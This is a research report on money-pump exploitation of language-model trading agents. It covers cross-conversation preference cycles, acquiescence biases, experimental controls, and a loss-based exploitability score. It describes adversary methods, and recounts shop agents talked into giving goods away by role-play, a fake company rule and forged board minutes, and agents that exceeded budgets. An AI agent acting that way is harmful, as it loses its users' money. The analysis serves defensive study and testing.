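An experimenter can run the coffee drinker's money pump on a model by making each offer in a new conversation. A separate program records the model's current voucher and cash. In each conversation, the program sends the model one offer and the name of the voucher it holds, then updates the record if the model accepts.

| Conversation | Voucher the model holds | Offer | Account if it accepts |
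|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C for A and $1 | C and $9 |
| 2 | C | B for C and $1 | B and $8 |
| 3 | B | A for B and $1 | A and $7 |
| 4 | A | C for A and $1 | C and $6 |

No conversation includes a record of earlier trades. The fourth conversation repeats the first word for word, so a model that always answers the same question the same way will pay until the $10 is gone. Stating the cash balance helps little, because a balance of $7 doesn't show that the model started with $10.

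Without an account that settles each trade and sets up the next offer, the same answers would show only a preference cycle.

A refusal doesn't change the model either, so the adversary can open a new conversation and try again. The noisy chooser described earlier accepts 22% of offers at a fee of 1.28 noise units. An adversary who repeats each refused offer needs about 14 conversations per lap and collects 3.84 units in fees. At a fee of 3 units, the adversary needs about 63 conversations per lap and collects 9 units. Noise slows this pump but doesn't stop it if conversations cost almost nothing, so an experimenter has to fix the number of offers in advance and count the refusals.

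Asking again may not produce a different answer, though. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a simple game against an unseen opponent, with a new conversation for every decision. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it made the same choice in all 40 conversations for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt.

When the payoffs gave the models little reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4 picked the first one listed in all 1,440 conversations, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. An adversary might exploit this tendency by always listing the swap first, but the models Foster tested paid no fee for choosing the first option, and a fee could change their answers.

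### Which defenses still work

Several of the defenses that protect a person need a memory, which the model has only if someone supplies it.

| Defense | Does it work across separate conversations? |
|---|---|
| Noticing that money is disappearing | Only if the model receives a list of past trades |
| Keeping to a plan | Only if the model receives the plan |
| Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down | Only if the model receives a list of those options |
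| Looking ahead | Only if the prompt describes the coming offers |
| Following a fixed ranking | Yes |
| Following a standing instruction | Yes, if every conversation includes it |
| Limiting total spending | Yes, if a program outside the model enforces the limit |

A fixed ranking protects a model that has no memory of earlier trades, because the model only accepts swaps that move it up the list. If it always ranks A above B and B above C, it refuses to swap A for C. If it starts with C, it may pay for B and then for A, but it stops there. With 100 items, it can pay for at most 99 swaps. A developer could put a ranking in the standing instructions or forbid the model to pay for swaps, although a ban would also prevent swaps the user wants.

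A spending limit stops this pump only if it covers all the conversations together. Each conversation costs the user only $1, so a limit of $5 per conversation is never reached. A total limit of $5 stops the pump after five swaps, but the user has lost $5 by then.

Whether the model or a separate program enforces the limit also matters. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested models that negotiated purchases for users. All of them kept to budgets at or above the retail price, but some overspent when the budget was set below the seller's cost. In the simulated market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a program checked orders before they reached the market, and an agent that broke the budget rules lost its turn.

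A ledger in the prompt gives the model a record of the whole chain. Before the third swap, the ledger would show that the model had paid $1 to exchange A for C and another $1 to exchange C for B. The model could then calculate that paying $1 more to get A back would leave it with its original voucher and $3 less. The ledger should also list refusals, because otherwise the adversary can keep repeating an offer the model has refused.

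The adversary must not be able to edit the ledger, and there are good reasons not to let the model edit it either. *Agentic Trading* (2026) argues that a trading agent should be able to read its account, but that only the trading system should update it. Otherwise the model could leave out a trade or record one that never happened.

### Agents with notes and accounts

A model may not use a record it is given. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a user's peanut allergy but ignored it when recommending a Thai dish. The best systems tested in the paper acted appropriately on at most two-thirds of the preferences they remembered. Foster also asked models to pick between two letters with stated probabilities, and the models didn't reliably follow those probabilities even when shown their previous choices.

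The earlier text can also change a model's answers in unintended ways. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a version of Llama 3.1 answered some repeated questions differently depending on the conversation before them.

Evidence on whether memory helps models trade is mixed. *LiveMACE* (2026) compared pairs of trading accounts that used the same model, one with persistent memory and one without. The account with memory finished $185 ahead for DeepSeek-V3.2 and $222 ahead for Grok-4.20, on balances of about $10,000. But Qwen3-Max earned 0.33% with memory and 6.83% without it. These three cases were selected and had one pair of accounts each, so they show that memory can help or hurt but not which is more common. Memory may also preserve mistakes. *MerchantBench*, which had models run simulated online shops for a year, reports that some reinforced incorrect assumptions through their memory.

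Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tested an agent with real money by having it run a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase, the agent had a tool for keeping notes. *Project Vend*, by Willison, quotes the agent's instructions, which included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent still lost money over time.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, had software for tracking customers and orders, and had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic compares the procedures to institutional memory, but it also upgraded the model during this period, so the improvement can't be credited to the records alone.

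Anthropic also gave the shop agent a manager agent that ran on the same model. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. A second agent is a weak check on the first if both make the same mistakes.

None of these experiments tested the same chain of losing offers with and without a ledger, so they don't show how well a ledger protects against a money pump. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with memory, notes that tests of financial agents measure their returns but not whether anyone can trace and reverse a wrong trade.

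### Choices and prices from separate conversations

A pump with one step per conversation works only if the model's answers in separate conversations conflict predictably. A preregistered 2026 experiment looked for preference reversals in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Its results are provisional, because the author reported them in a forum post with a draft paper and asked readers for criticism.

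The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a P-bet and a D-bet, and eight more pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, each of the four models was asked in three separate calls which gamble it preferred, its selling price for the first and its selling price for the second. It had no memory of its other answers. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, this came to 25,920 calls.

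Because each answer came from its own call, no single call could contain a reversal. The author therefore calculated how often a randomly chosen preference would conflict with randomly chosen prices. If a is the share of choices that favor the P-bet, and b is how often the P-bet has the higher price (with ties counting half), then

inconsistency rate = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

Suppose a model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time. If its choices and prices are paired at random, it chooses the P-bet and prices the D-bet higher in 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%, of pairings. It chooses the D-bet and prices the P-bet higher in 0.2 × 0.35, or 7%. The inconsistency rate is therefore 59%.

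Some of that conflict could come from pairing the answers at random. The lower bound is the conflict that would remain if the answers were paired to agree as often as possible, and it equals the difference between a and b. Here it is 45%, because the model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time but can give prices consistent with that choice only 35% of the time.

The table shows the average results for the main prompt format.

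| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P, priced D higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose D, priced P higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

A model that answered by tossing coins would have an inconsistency rate of 50%, so a rate of 48.4% could by itself be due to chance. But coin tosses would make the two kinds of conflict equally common, and these models mostly made the same kind as people do. With only ten answers per question, coin tosses would also give a lower bound close to zero, but still above it.

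More reasoning reduced the inconsistency rate for all four models, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from steadier answers. The part of the rate above the lower bound fell from 14.2 percentage points to 3.6, while the lower bound fell only from 34.2% to 27.1%. Most of the remaining inconsistency is therefore the kind an adversary can expect to find again in the next conversation.

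The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles. Being asked for a price may lead the models, like people, to give more weight to the size of the prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments, and the results fit either explanation.

### From separate answers to a pump

The 2026 experiment made no trades, so the violations it found were static. To pump the model, a trader would sell it the D-bet, swap that for the P-bet, and then buy the P-bet back. Each step would happen in a separate conversation, and an account would hold the model's bet between conversations.

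The model would first have to buy the D-bet at a high enough price. The experiment measured only selling prices, and the pump often fails on people at this step because their buying prices are lower. The inconsistency rate also doesn't measure profit, because it counts a price difference of 30 cents the same as one of $10.

The model would then have to give up a D-bet that it owned. One prompt format described the choice in terms of ownership, which is closer to a swap than an ordinary choice is, but the model still didn't have to complete a trade.

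All three steps also have to succeed. If the model buys the D-bet and then refuses the swap, it has an overpriced bet that might still win.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested prices closer to those a shopping agent would use. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a user wanted. In separate calls, they asked each model what the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

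Suppose a model says the user would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $350 and up to $300 for one listed at $280. The first flight is then the better deal by $30. If the model says in another call that the second flight could cost $10 more and still be as attractive as the first, it is now treating the second flight as the better deal, which contradicts its earlier valuations.

The two methods gave significantly different values in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the preferred offer clearly differed in only 2% to 13%. This reversal rate may be lower than in the gambling experiment partly because both answers are amounts of money, and partly because Ford and colleagues counted only reversals that were unlikely to be due to chance.

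They also compared direct valuations with valuations made in steps, which comes closer to a money pump. Suppose a model values a move from offer X to Y at $20 and from Y to Z at $20, but values Z only $30 above X in a direct comparison. An adversary trading at those values could charge the model $40 for the two steps and pay it $30 to return to X, for a calculated loss to the model of $10 per cycle. The direct and stepwise values differed significantly in 6% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean it is harder to exploit, since noisier answers also make a difference harder to detect.

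### One agent or several

If a language model's trades in three separate conversations add up to a loss, it isn't obvious that any one agent has been inconsistent. Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have the same beliefs and desires in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one. The conflicting answers come from one irrational agent on the first view, but from separate agents on the second, like the bets of the married couple in Christensen's comparison.

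Goldstein thinks his argument is a problem mainly for the first kind of agent. But he asks whether a person who bets consistently only when they remember their earlier bets would have rational beliefs. If we would call that person one agent with a bad memory, then lacking a record of earlier bets doesn't by itself make each conversation a separate agent.

The case for treating a model as several agents is stronger when its instructions differ between conversations. A business might use one prompt to decide which sales lead to call first and another to price the leads. The model's answers under the two prompts could conflict even if its answers under each were consistent. *PriceBench* (2026) found that changing the format of a hotel-booking prompt changed how sharply models chose and the dollar values implied by their choices, but not the direction of their preferences. This suggests that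 some preferences carry over between prompts, but the dollar values at which an adversary would trade do not.

A change of model version is like a change of mind. If an old version pays to swap A for B and its replacement pays to swap back, each version may still have a consistent ranking. To attribute a loss to one agent, an experimenter should therefore keep the model version, standing instructions and settings the same, and change only the holdings and the offer.

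The account's owner loses the same amount whether we count the conversations as one agent or several. So for measuring losses, it makes sense to treat all the conversations that trade from one account as a single trader, even if they don't form a single mind.

Conversely, one model can trade from many accounts. Foster points out that what an opponent learns against one copy of a model could help it against others. An adversary that found a working $3 cycle could run it once on each of 1,000 users and take $3,000. No user's ledger would show a second cycle, so a defense that noticed the loss only after a user's first cycle would be too late.

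### Who pays

When a model spends a user's money, the user bears any loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had $100 and a Claude agent that bought and sold belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking users to approve any of them. Anthropic then adjusted each person's payment for what their agent had bought and sold, and people exchanged the goods.

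One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agents had only the information people gave them in an interview of less than ten minutes. A perfect record of the agent's trades wouldn't have prevented this purchase, because the first snowboard hadn't come from any of those trades.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model and no goods were delivered. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one; the median price was $12. These differences came from bargaining, not from a money pump. But people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so they might also fail to notice a pump that took a dollar at a time.

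Anthropic says that legal frameworks don't exist yet for models that make transactions on people's behalf. On its product page, *Claude for commerce*, it offers businesses limits on what an agent can add to a cart or refund, and a way to pass decisions to a human. But if the human sees only the current purchase, a $1 swap will look as harmless to them as it does to the model.

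## Telling exploitability from a model's habit of saying yes

A model may pay $1 to swap one coffee voucher for another even if it has no preference between them. Developers train assistants to be helpful, and a helpful assistant may accept a trade just because someone proposed it. An experimenter who sees it accept every trade in a cycle could then mistake a habit of saying yes for cyclic preferences.

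Several habits can have this effect:

- Acquiescence is a tendency to accept or agree with an offer whatever its content.
- Deference means accepting an offer because of who makes it or who seems to want it.
- Role-play means treating the exchange as a game or story and doing what the character would do.
- Position bias means choosing an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a list.

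*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests how training could make models acquiescent and deferential. Developers reward models for answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement, so a model may concede too early in a negotiation even if it reasons well. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that the person persuading the model may be the user's opponent. Giving in may be good service when the model is talking to the user, but it can lose the user money when the model is dealing with a seller.

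### Whether models lean toward yes

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on thousands of questions about legal texts. One version of each question offered two answers, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Another asked for a yes or no, as in "Is this clause valid?" An acquiescent model would find more clauses valid in the yes-or-no version, but in English all five models found fewer valid. GPT-4o gave the negative answer to 1,265 of 3,394 questions in the two-option version and to 2,145 in the yes-or-no version.

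The models Braun tested seem to have leaned toward rejecting the claim they were asked about, which in a trade might mean turning down the offer. Braun concludes instead that they favored the word "no" whatever it meant, but the counts fit that explanation less well. When asked whether it *disagreed* that a clause was valid, GPT-4o should have said no 2,129 times to match its two-option answers, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said no less often than their two-option answers implied.

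These models are now old, and the tendency to favor yes or no varies from model to model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models that strongly favored yes and others that strongly favored no.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and risk-taking. Some statements on the personality test point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A model that agrees with both shows a bias toward agreement. The average of the two answers measures the bias, and half the difference between them measures the trait. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models on the personality test, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. More capable models showed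 less bias. Training to please people does not easily explain the bias, because some models tended to agree and others to disagree.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action or, in other versions of the question, whether it opposed the action, and varied the order and labels of the answers. With "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was 91 percentage points less likely to favor an action when "yes" meant favoring it than when "no" did. Avoiding the word "yes" accounted for 70 of those points, and a preference for the last answer listed accounted for the other 21.

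GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased in that test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the model showed a strong bias toward affirming whatever the question proposed, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this in the earlier test. More reasoning reduced the score to 0.22. The bias toward affirming isn't deference, since nobody in these tests expressed a view for the model to agree with.

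Wording and position affected a model's choices most when the model was nearly undecided, and had no effect when it clearly favored one course of action. Neighboring items in a money pump's cycle are often close in value, like cups that differ by one lump of sugar, so habits could determine many of the trades.

### Shopping agents that follow a nudge

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop on a realistic website. Each agent saw two product pages and had to add one product to its cart. In some trials, the researchers added a line to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!"

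When the two products had the same rating and price, such a line raised GPT-5's chance of choosing the product by 53 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 62. It had no effect on GPT-4.1 Nano, which almost always chose whichever product it saw first. Most of the other models leaned toward the product they saw second. As described earlier, some newer models also tend to pick the first action listed when they have little reason to prefer either action.

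Thirty people made the same kinds of choices, but only between products whose ratings and prices could differ, so the fair comparison is with the agents' choices between those same products. For these products, the added line moved people's choices by 10 points, GPT-5's by 13 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37. Some agents were therefore much easier to influence than people, but GPT-5 was only slightly easier.

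An agent that follows a nudge between two equally good products at the same price loses nothing. When ratings matched but prices didn't, 14 of the 17 models significantly favored the cheaper product. Most of them would probably refuse to pay extra for an identical item if they saw both prices side by side. In a money pump, they see only a single offer to accept or reject.

Cherep and colleagues also told six models how the user felt about expert recommendations. Agents told that the user valued them highly almost always chose the recommended product, even if it was worse in other ways. When told that the user distrusted experts, the agents were almost unaffected by the recommendation. This is partly what a user would want, but the agents treated a mild statement of taste almost as an order. An adversary who could write such a statement into the instructions might not need any other trick.

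### Shopkeepers talked out of their profits

Customers of Anthropic's office shop got concessions by asking for them. In the first phase, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, and employees talked it into giving them discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. One employee asked why it offered staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent praised the question and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

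Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also didn't take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which it could have bought for $15. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit.

Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tried a similar machine in their newsroom, as described in a *Journal* article republished by To Vima. Its AI agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually declared a free-for-all. Another cited a made-up company rule against charging for goods, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also bought and gave away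 a PlayStation 5, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

Anthropic then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a manager agent. The new version held out for a while, until a reporter produced fake board minutes suspending the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the minutes and made everything free again.

The Soviet episode looks like role-play, and the fake rule and minutes look like deference to authority. But Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals because the long conversations had filled its context window. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. These episodes show that people can talk such an agent into losing real money, but they can't show how much each habit contributed. None was a money pump, because the agent gave up its goods and never got them back.

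Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of whole shops and cafés, Fortune (2026) reports.

### Playing a part

Evidence on role-play is mixed. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 to divide budgets, sometimes after assigning them an age, gender, occupation or other trait. The assigned traits didn't significantly change how consistent the choices were, though they did change what the models chose in a separate set of games. If this holds for trades, role-play may change a model's preferences without making a preference cycle more likely. But Wen's study, described earlier, found that acting as a specialist made a model's choices less consistent.

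*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that an assigned personality changed the price and the chance of a deal in a bargaining game. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, after allowing for the higher asking prices the aggressive sellers had set. The agents could still stay in character, and one spoke throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its user had asked.

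An agent can also start playing a role without being told to. One agent in that market claimed it had been busy moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects it was imitating a person chatting online. A model might similarly accept every voucher swap in a series because it reads them as a story about a gullible customer and plays the customer, but none of these studies tested that.

### Controls for a money-pump experiment

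An experimenter can separate these habits from a preference cycle by changing one feature of the offer at a time. In the cycle used so far, which runs in the forward direction, the coffee drinker pays for C, then B, then A.

| Change to the offer | Model with a preference cycle | Model with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Make the offers in the reverse direction | Refuses | Still accepts, if acquiescent |
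| Offer an identical voucher for the same fee | Refuses | Still accepts, if acquiescent |
| Ask whether it wants to decline, so that "yes" means no trade | Makes the same trades | Declines more, if it favors "yes" |
| List "decline" before "accept" | Makes the same trades | Trades more or less, if it has a position bias |
| Have the user, a seller or a program make the offer | Makes the same trades | Trades more for some of them, if deferential |
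| Give it a stated goal and a real budget | Makes the same trades | May stop accepting, if it was playing a part |

Balancing the wording isn't always enough, as GPT-5.6 Luna's answers show. Huang found that it worked better to have the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of these responses, and two different recording models agreed 99.3% of the time. The experimenter would carry out a swap only after the second model had recorded an acceptance.

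The most direct test of deference is to change the speaker while keeping the offer the same, and none of the studies described here did this with a money pump. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), agents made requests of other agents, with no real money involved. Rephrasing a request gained little, and the choice of receiving model mattered more. The user's presence should also stay the same across conditions, because *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that it can change how an agent negotiates.

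If the goal is to "keep as much cash as possible", a model would refuse every paid swap, so the test would not show which cups it prefers. A better goal is to finish with a voucher it likes and as much cash as it can keep without giving up a cup it would rather have. The user-profile results suggest that mentioning only one of these aims could lead the model to neglect the other.

A real budget may help, but the newsroom agent had one and still played a Soviet vending machine.

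### An invented example

In an invented example, a model is offered swaps that each carry a $1 fee. It accepts each of the three forward swaps 70% of the time, each reverse swap 65% of the time, and a swap of its voucher for an identical one 60% of the time.

A preference for one cup over another can't explain the 60%, because the model gets the same cup. The cups themselves can explain only the other 10 points of the forward rate, and 5 of those also appear in the reverse direction. Meyer and colleagues' method gives a similar answer. The average of the two directions, 67.5%, measures the model's readiness to accept, and half the difference, 2.5 points, measures how much the model favors one direction. The pattern therefore points mainly to compliance.

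If the model had accepted 70% of forward swaps, 5% of reverse swaps and 2% of identical ones, it would point to a cycle.

The difference between 70% and 65% could also be chance. With 100 offers in each direction, a gap of that size or larger would often appear even if the true rates were equal. The experimenter would need about 1,400 offers in each direction to reliably detect a true difference of five percentage points.

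Averaging over the three swaps can also mislead. A model that ranks C above B and B above A, and trades only on that ranking, accepts one of the three forward swaps and two of the three reverse ones. Its acceptance rates are 33% forward and 67% reverse, even though its preferences don't form a cycle. In a cycle, the model must favor the same direction on all three swaps, so the experimenter has to report the results for each swap separately.

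The 60% could have other causes. The model may have treated the identical vouchers as different, which the experimenter can check by asking it what it would hold after the swap. It may also accept at random, in which case it should accept less often at a higher fee, as the noisy chooser does. If it pays $3 for an identical voucher as often as it pays $1, acquiescence is the more likely cause.

### When caution hides a cycle

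An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model has consistent preferences because it refuses to trade. Suppose a model with a real preference cycle turns down nine offers out of ten without considering them. It considers the rest, and accepts 90% of the forward swaps and 10% of the reverse ones. Its overall acceptance rates are 9% and 1%. It would accept three forward offers in a row less than once in a thousand attempts, so an experimenter who counted only completed laps would probably see none.

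The cycle would still show in the individual swaps. The model would accept about nine in a hundred offers of each forward swap and about one in a hundred offers of each reverse swap. The experimenter could also remove the fee, or require the model to choose between two vouchers instead of letting it keep what it has. If the cycle appears only then, the model's preferences are still inconsistent, but its caution keeps it from losing money.

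It also helps to include some offers that no sensible trader would refuse, such as a better cup plus a dollar. A model that refuses these is cautious about trading in general, so its other refusals are weak evidence of its preferences. The shop agent that turned down $100 for a six-pack would have failed this test.

Wang and colleagues mention replies stating that an AI language model can't make decisions or accept payment. Such a reply isn't a decision about the trade, so counting it as a refusal in a money-pump experiment would make the model look harder to exploit than it is. Only four of the 12 published studies the team reviewed reported how often models gave unusable answers.

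Two biases can also cancel out. Huang found that Gemini 3 Flash had a strong bias toward "no" and a weaker bias toward the first answer listed. With "yes" listed first, it seemed almost unbiased. A trading test that always listed "accept" first could miss both biases.

### Whether compliance should count

The argument for counting compliance as exploitability is that the account's owner loses money even if the model's preferences are consistent. An adversary who can sell the invented model a voucher it already holds earns an average of 60 cents per offer and doesn't need to find a preference cycle. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tended to concede and seek acceptance when trading, and warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation.

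The case against calling a compliant model's losses a money pump is that the model may not be inconsistent. It might consistently prefer to agree with whoever is talking to it, just as some people would rather tip too much than have an awkward conversation. The term would suggest that the model has a preference cycle. Such losses would also be easy to produce and then report as evidence that language models are irrational.

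This report's definition of exploitability covers realized losses whatever their cause, so losses from a habit of saying yes count. But a loss is evidence of a preference cycle only to the extent that it exceeds what the model loses on the reverse swaps and on swaps of identical vouchers.

The cause matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. Training a model to rank the three cups consistently would remove a cycle, but it might leave the model just as willing to pay for an identical voucher. Better information about the other side may not help either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents accurately understood what the other side wanted, but this knowledge didn't reliably get them better deals.

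A model that grants fewer requests of one kind can also grant more of another. When Anthropic gave its shop agent a manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the agent gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these lost the shop the full price of a sale. The price checks described earlier, which made the agent look up what an item would cost however much the customer wanted a low price, worked better.

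## Turning extracted money into a comparable score

A successful money pump shows that a model can be exploited, but not how easily. A model that loses $3 over three offers is easier to exploit than one that loses $3 over 3,000, or one that loses $3 only after the adversary has spent a week looking for a cycle. To compare models, an experimenter has to divide the loss by a quantity such as the number of offers and test every model against the same adversary.

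### A money pump in grocery receipts

Economists have had such a score since 2011, when *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum) proposed the money pump index for purchases made at changing prices. Suppose a shopper makes the inconsistent tea and coffee purchases described earlier, each time spending $10 on one basket when the other would have cost $8. An arbitrager who knew this in advance could buy each basket at the prices where it costs $8 and sell it to her at the prices where it costs $10. The arbitrager would make $4 from the $20 she spends, so her index is 20%.

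For a cycle of n purchases, the index is

MPI = Σₖ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σₖ pₖ·xₖ,

where xₖ is the basket she buys at prices pₖ, pₖ·xₖ is what it costs, and the basket after the last one is the first. The top line is the arbitrager's profit and the bottom line is her spending.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households, using two years of food purchases at four grocery stores in a US city. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods. The choices of 396 households contained at least one contradiction. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213.

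The index covers only the months involved in a contradiction, so the $12.80 loss does not apply to every month. The median household with any contradictions had two contradictory pairs of months out of a possible 325. If those pairs covered four different months, losing 6% in each would come to about $51 over two years, less than 1% of the household's food spending.

The loss is also only computed, since nobody traded with these households. Echenique and colleagues call the arbitrager "a fictional character". A real one would have needed to know months ahead what each household would buy, and would have needed an initial stock of goods and a place to store items such as eggs and ice cream.

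Some of the contradictions may not be real, because the researchers used shelf prices and households with coupons paid less. Price errors as variable as the coupon discounts could account for every score. The statistical test tends to favor this explanation, but the researchers had to assume errors only a fifth as large before it rejected the explanation for even about 5% of the scores. Poorer households scored worse, and if they also used more coupons, part of that difference could come from errors in the recorded prices.

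### Averages, worst cases and totals

Twenty-six purchases can form more than 10²⁵ cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four purchases and took the mean or median index over the contradictions they found. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proved that computing the exact mean or median is impractical for large data sets, but that a computer can find the highest and lowest index quickly. The quick calculation is enough for an adversary, who needs only the most profitable cycle.

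Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, instead calculate the most an arbitrager could make from a shopper's whole purchase record by buying the same baskets in a cheaper order. They prove that this total equals the amount the shopper overpaid for what she got, under whichever stable tastes make that overpayment smallest.

The choice of measure matters in borderline cases. Suppose the tea drinker's first basket would have cost exactly $10 in the second week, instead of $8. She could still have afforded it, so her choices conflict, and the arbitrager's $2 gives an index of 10%. If a slightly different choice had made that basket cost $10.01, she couldn't have afforded it, and the index would fall to zero. Andrews, who considers the index for testing language models, sees such jumps as a drawback. Lanier and colleagues' total barely changes, since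 the arbitrager would still make $1.99. But the shopper's choices no longer contradict each other, so a positive total doesn't prove inconsistency in the usual sense.

### A score for losses that happen

A score for realized losses needs settled trades and something to compare them with. One simple version is

score = L/N − L₀/N₀,

where L is the money the model loses on completed laps, N is the number of offers it receives, and L₀ and N₀ are the same figures for control trades. Fees from an unfinished lap don't count, because they may have bought the model something it prefers.

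The hypothetical model in the previous section accepted 70% of forward swaps and 65% of reverse swaps at a $1 fee. If the adversary repeats every refused offer, the model loses about 70 cents per forward offer and 65 cents per reverse offer. Subtracting the reverse loss as a control gives a score of 5 cents. An experimenter should also report the 70 cents, because the account's owner loses that full amount.

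Dividing by the number of offers works when the goods are of similar value. Losing a dollar on a $5 coffee voucher is more serious than losing a dollar on a $500 flight, so for mixed goods it is better to divide by the value at stake. For bets, dividing by the total stake puts the realized loss in the same units as the arbitrage profit. If a model's forecasts imply a sure loss of 20 cents per dollar staked, but it loses only 2 cents per dollar when someone offers it the bets, the realized loss is a tenth of the computed one.

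Anyone reporting the score also has to name the adversary and state how many questions it may ask and how many offers it may make.

### Two models that change places

Two invented models, Alder and Birch, have preferences over the same 100 vouchers. Alder has far more preference cycles than Birch, but its preferences between vouchers are weak. The adversary may ask up to 300 questions, enough to check 100 random sets of three vouchers. As soon as it finds a cycle, it stops asking and makes 90 offers around that cycle. If it finds none, it makes no offers, and the experimenter records a loss of zero for each of the 90 offers it would have made. Both models refuse every control trade.

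| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of three that form a cycle | 10% | 1% |
| Most it will pay for a swap | 10 cents | $1 |
| Chance that the adversary finds a cycle | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| Average loss per offer at a 50-cent fee | 0 | 32 cents |
| Average loss per offer at a 10-cent fee | 10 cents | 6 cents |

Alder has ten times as many cycles as Birch, but at a fee of 50 cents it loses nothing because it won't pay that much for any of the swaps. At a fee of 10 cents, Alder loses more than Birch. Both models pay that fee, so the loss depends on whether the adversary finds a cycle, and Alder's are easier to find. With 3,000 questions, the adversary would almost certainly find a cycle in each model, and the two would tie at 10 cents.

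An adversary that adjusted its fee to each model would take 10 cents per offer from Alder and an average of 63 cents from Birch. It makes sense to publish the score at several fees and search budgets, because none of these figures is the true exploitability of either model.

### What else moves the score

Lanier and colleagues show theoretically that, in the long run, an arbitrager who foresees every price and purchase makes the same average profit per purchase as one who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs. This result assumes that the shopper's habits never change and that she always buys what she wants from the arbitrager. In a test of 90 offers to a model that can refuse, a better-informed adversary may extract much more money. If the adversary is a language model, replacing it with a newer version could raise everyone's scores, so experimenters should keep the old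 version for comparisons.

Searching for a cycle also costs the adversary money. If each question costs 5 cents, the adversary spends about $1.50 on 30 questions to find a cycle in Alder, then earns $9 at the 10-cent fee. Searching Birch costs $9.51 on average and earns $5.71, so it is unprofitable. These costs shouldn't go into the model's score, because the model loses the same amount whatever the adversary spent. Reporting them separately shows whether exploiting the model would be profitable.

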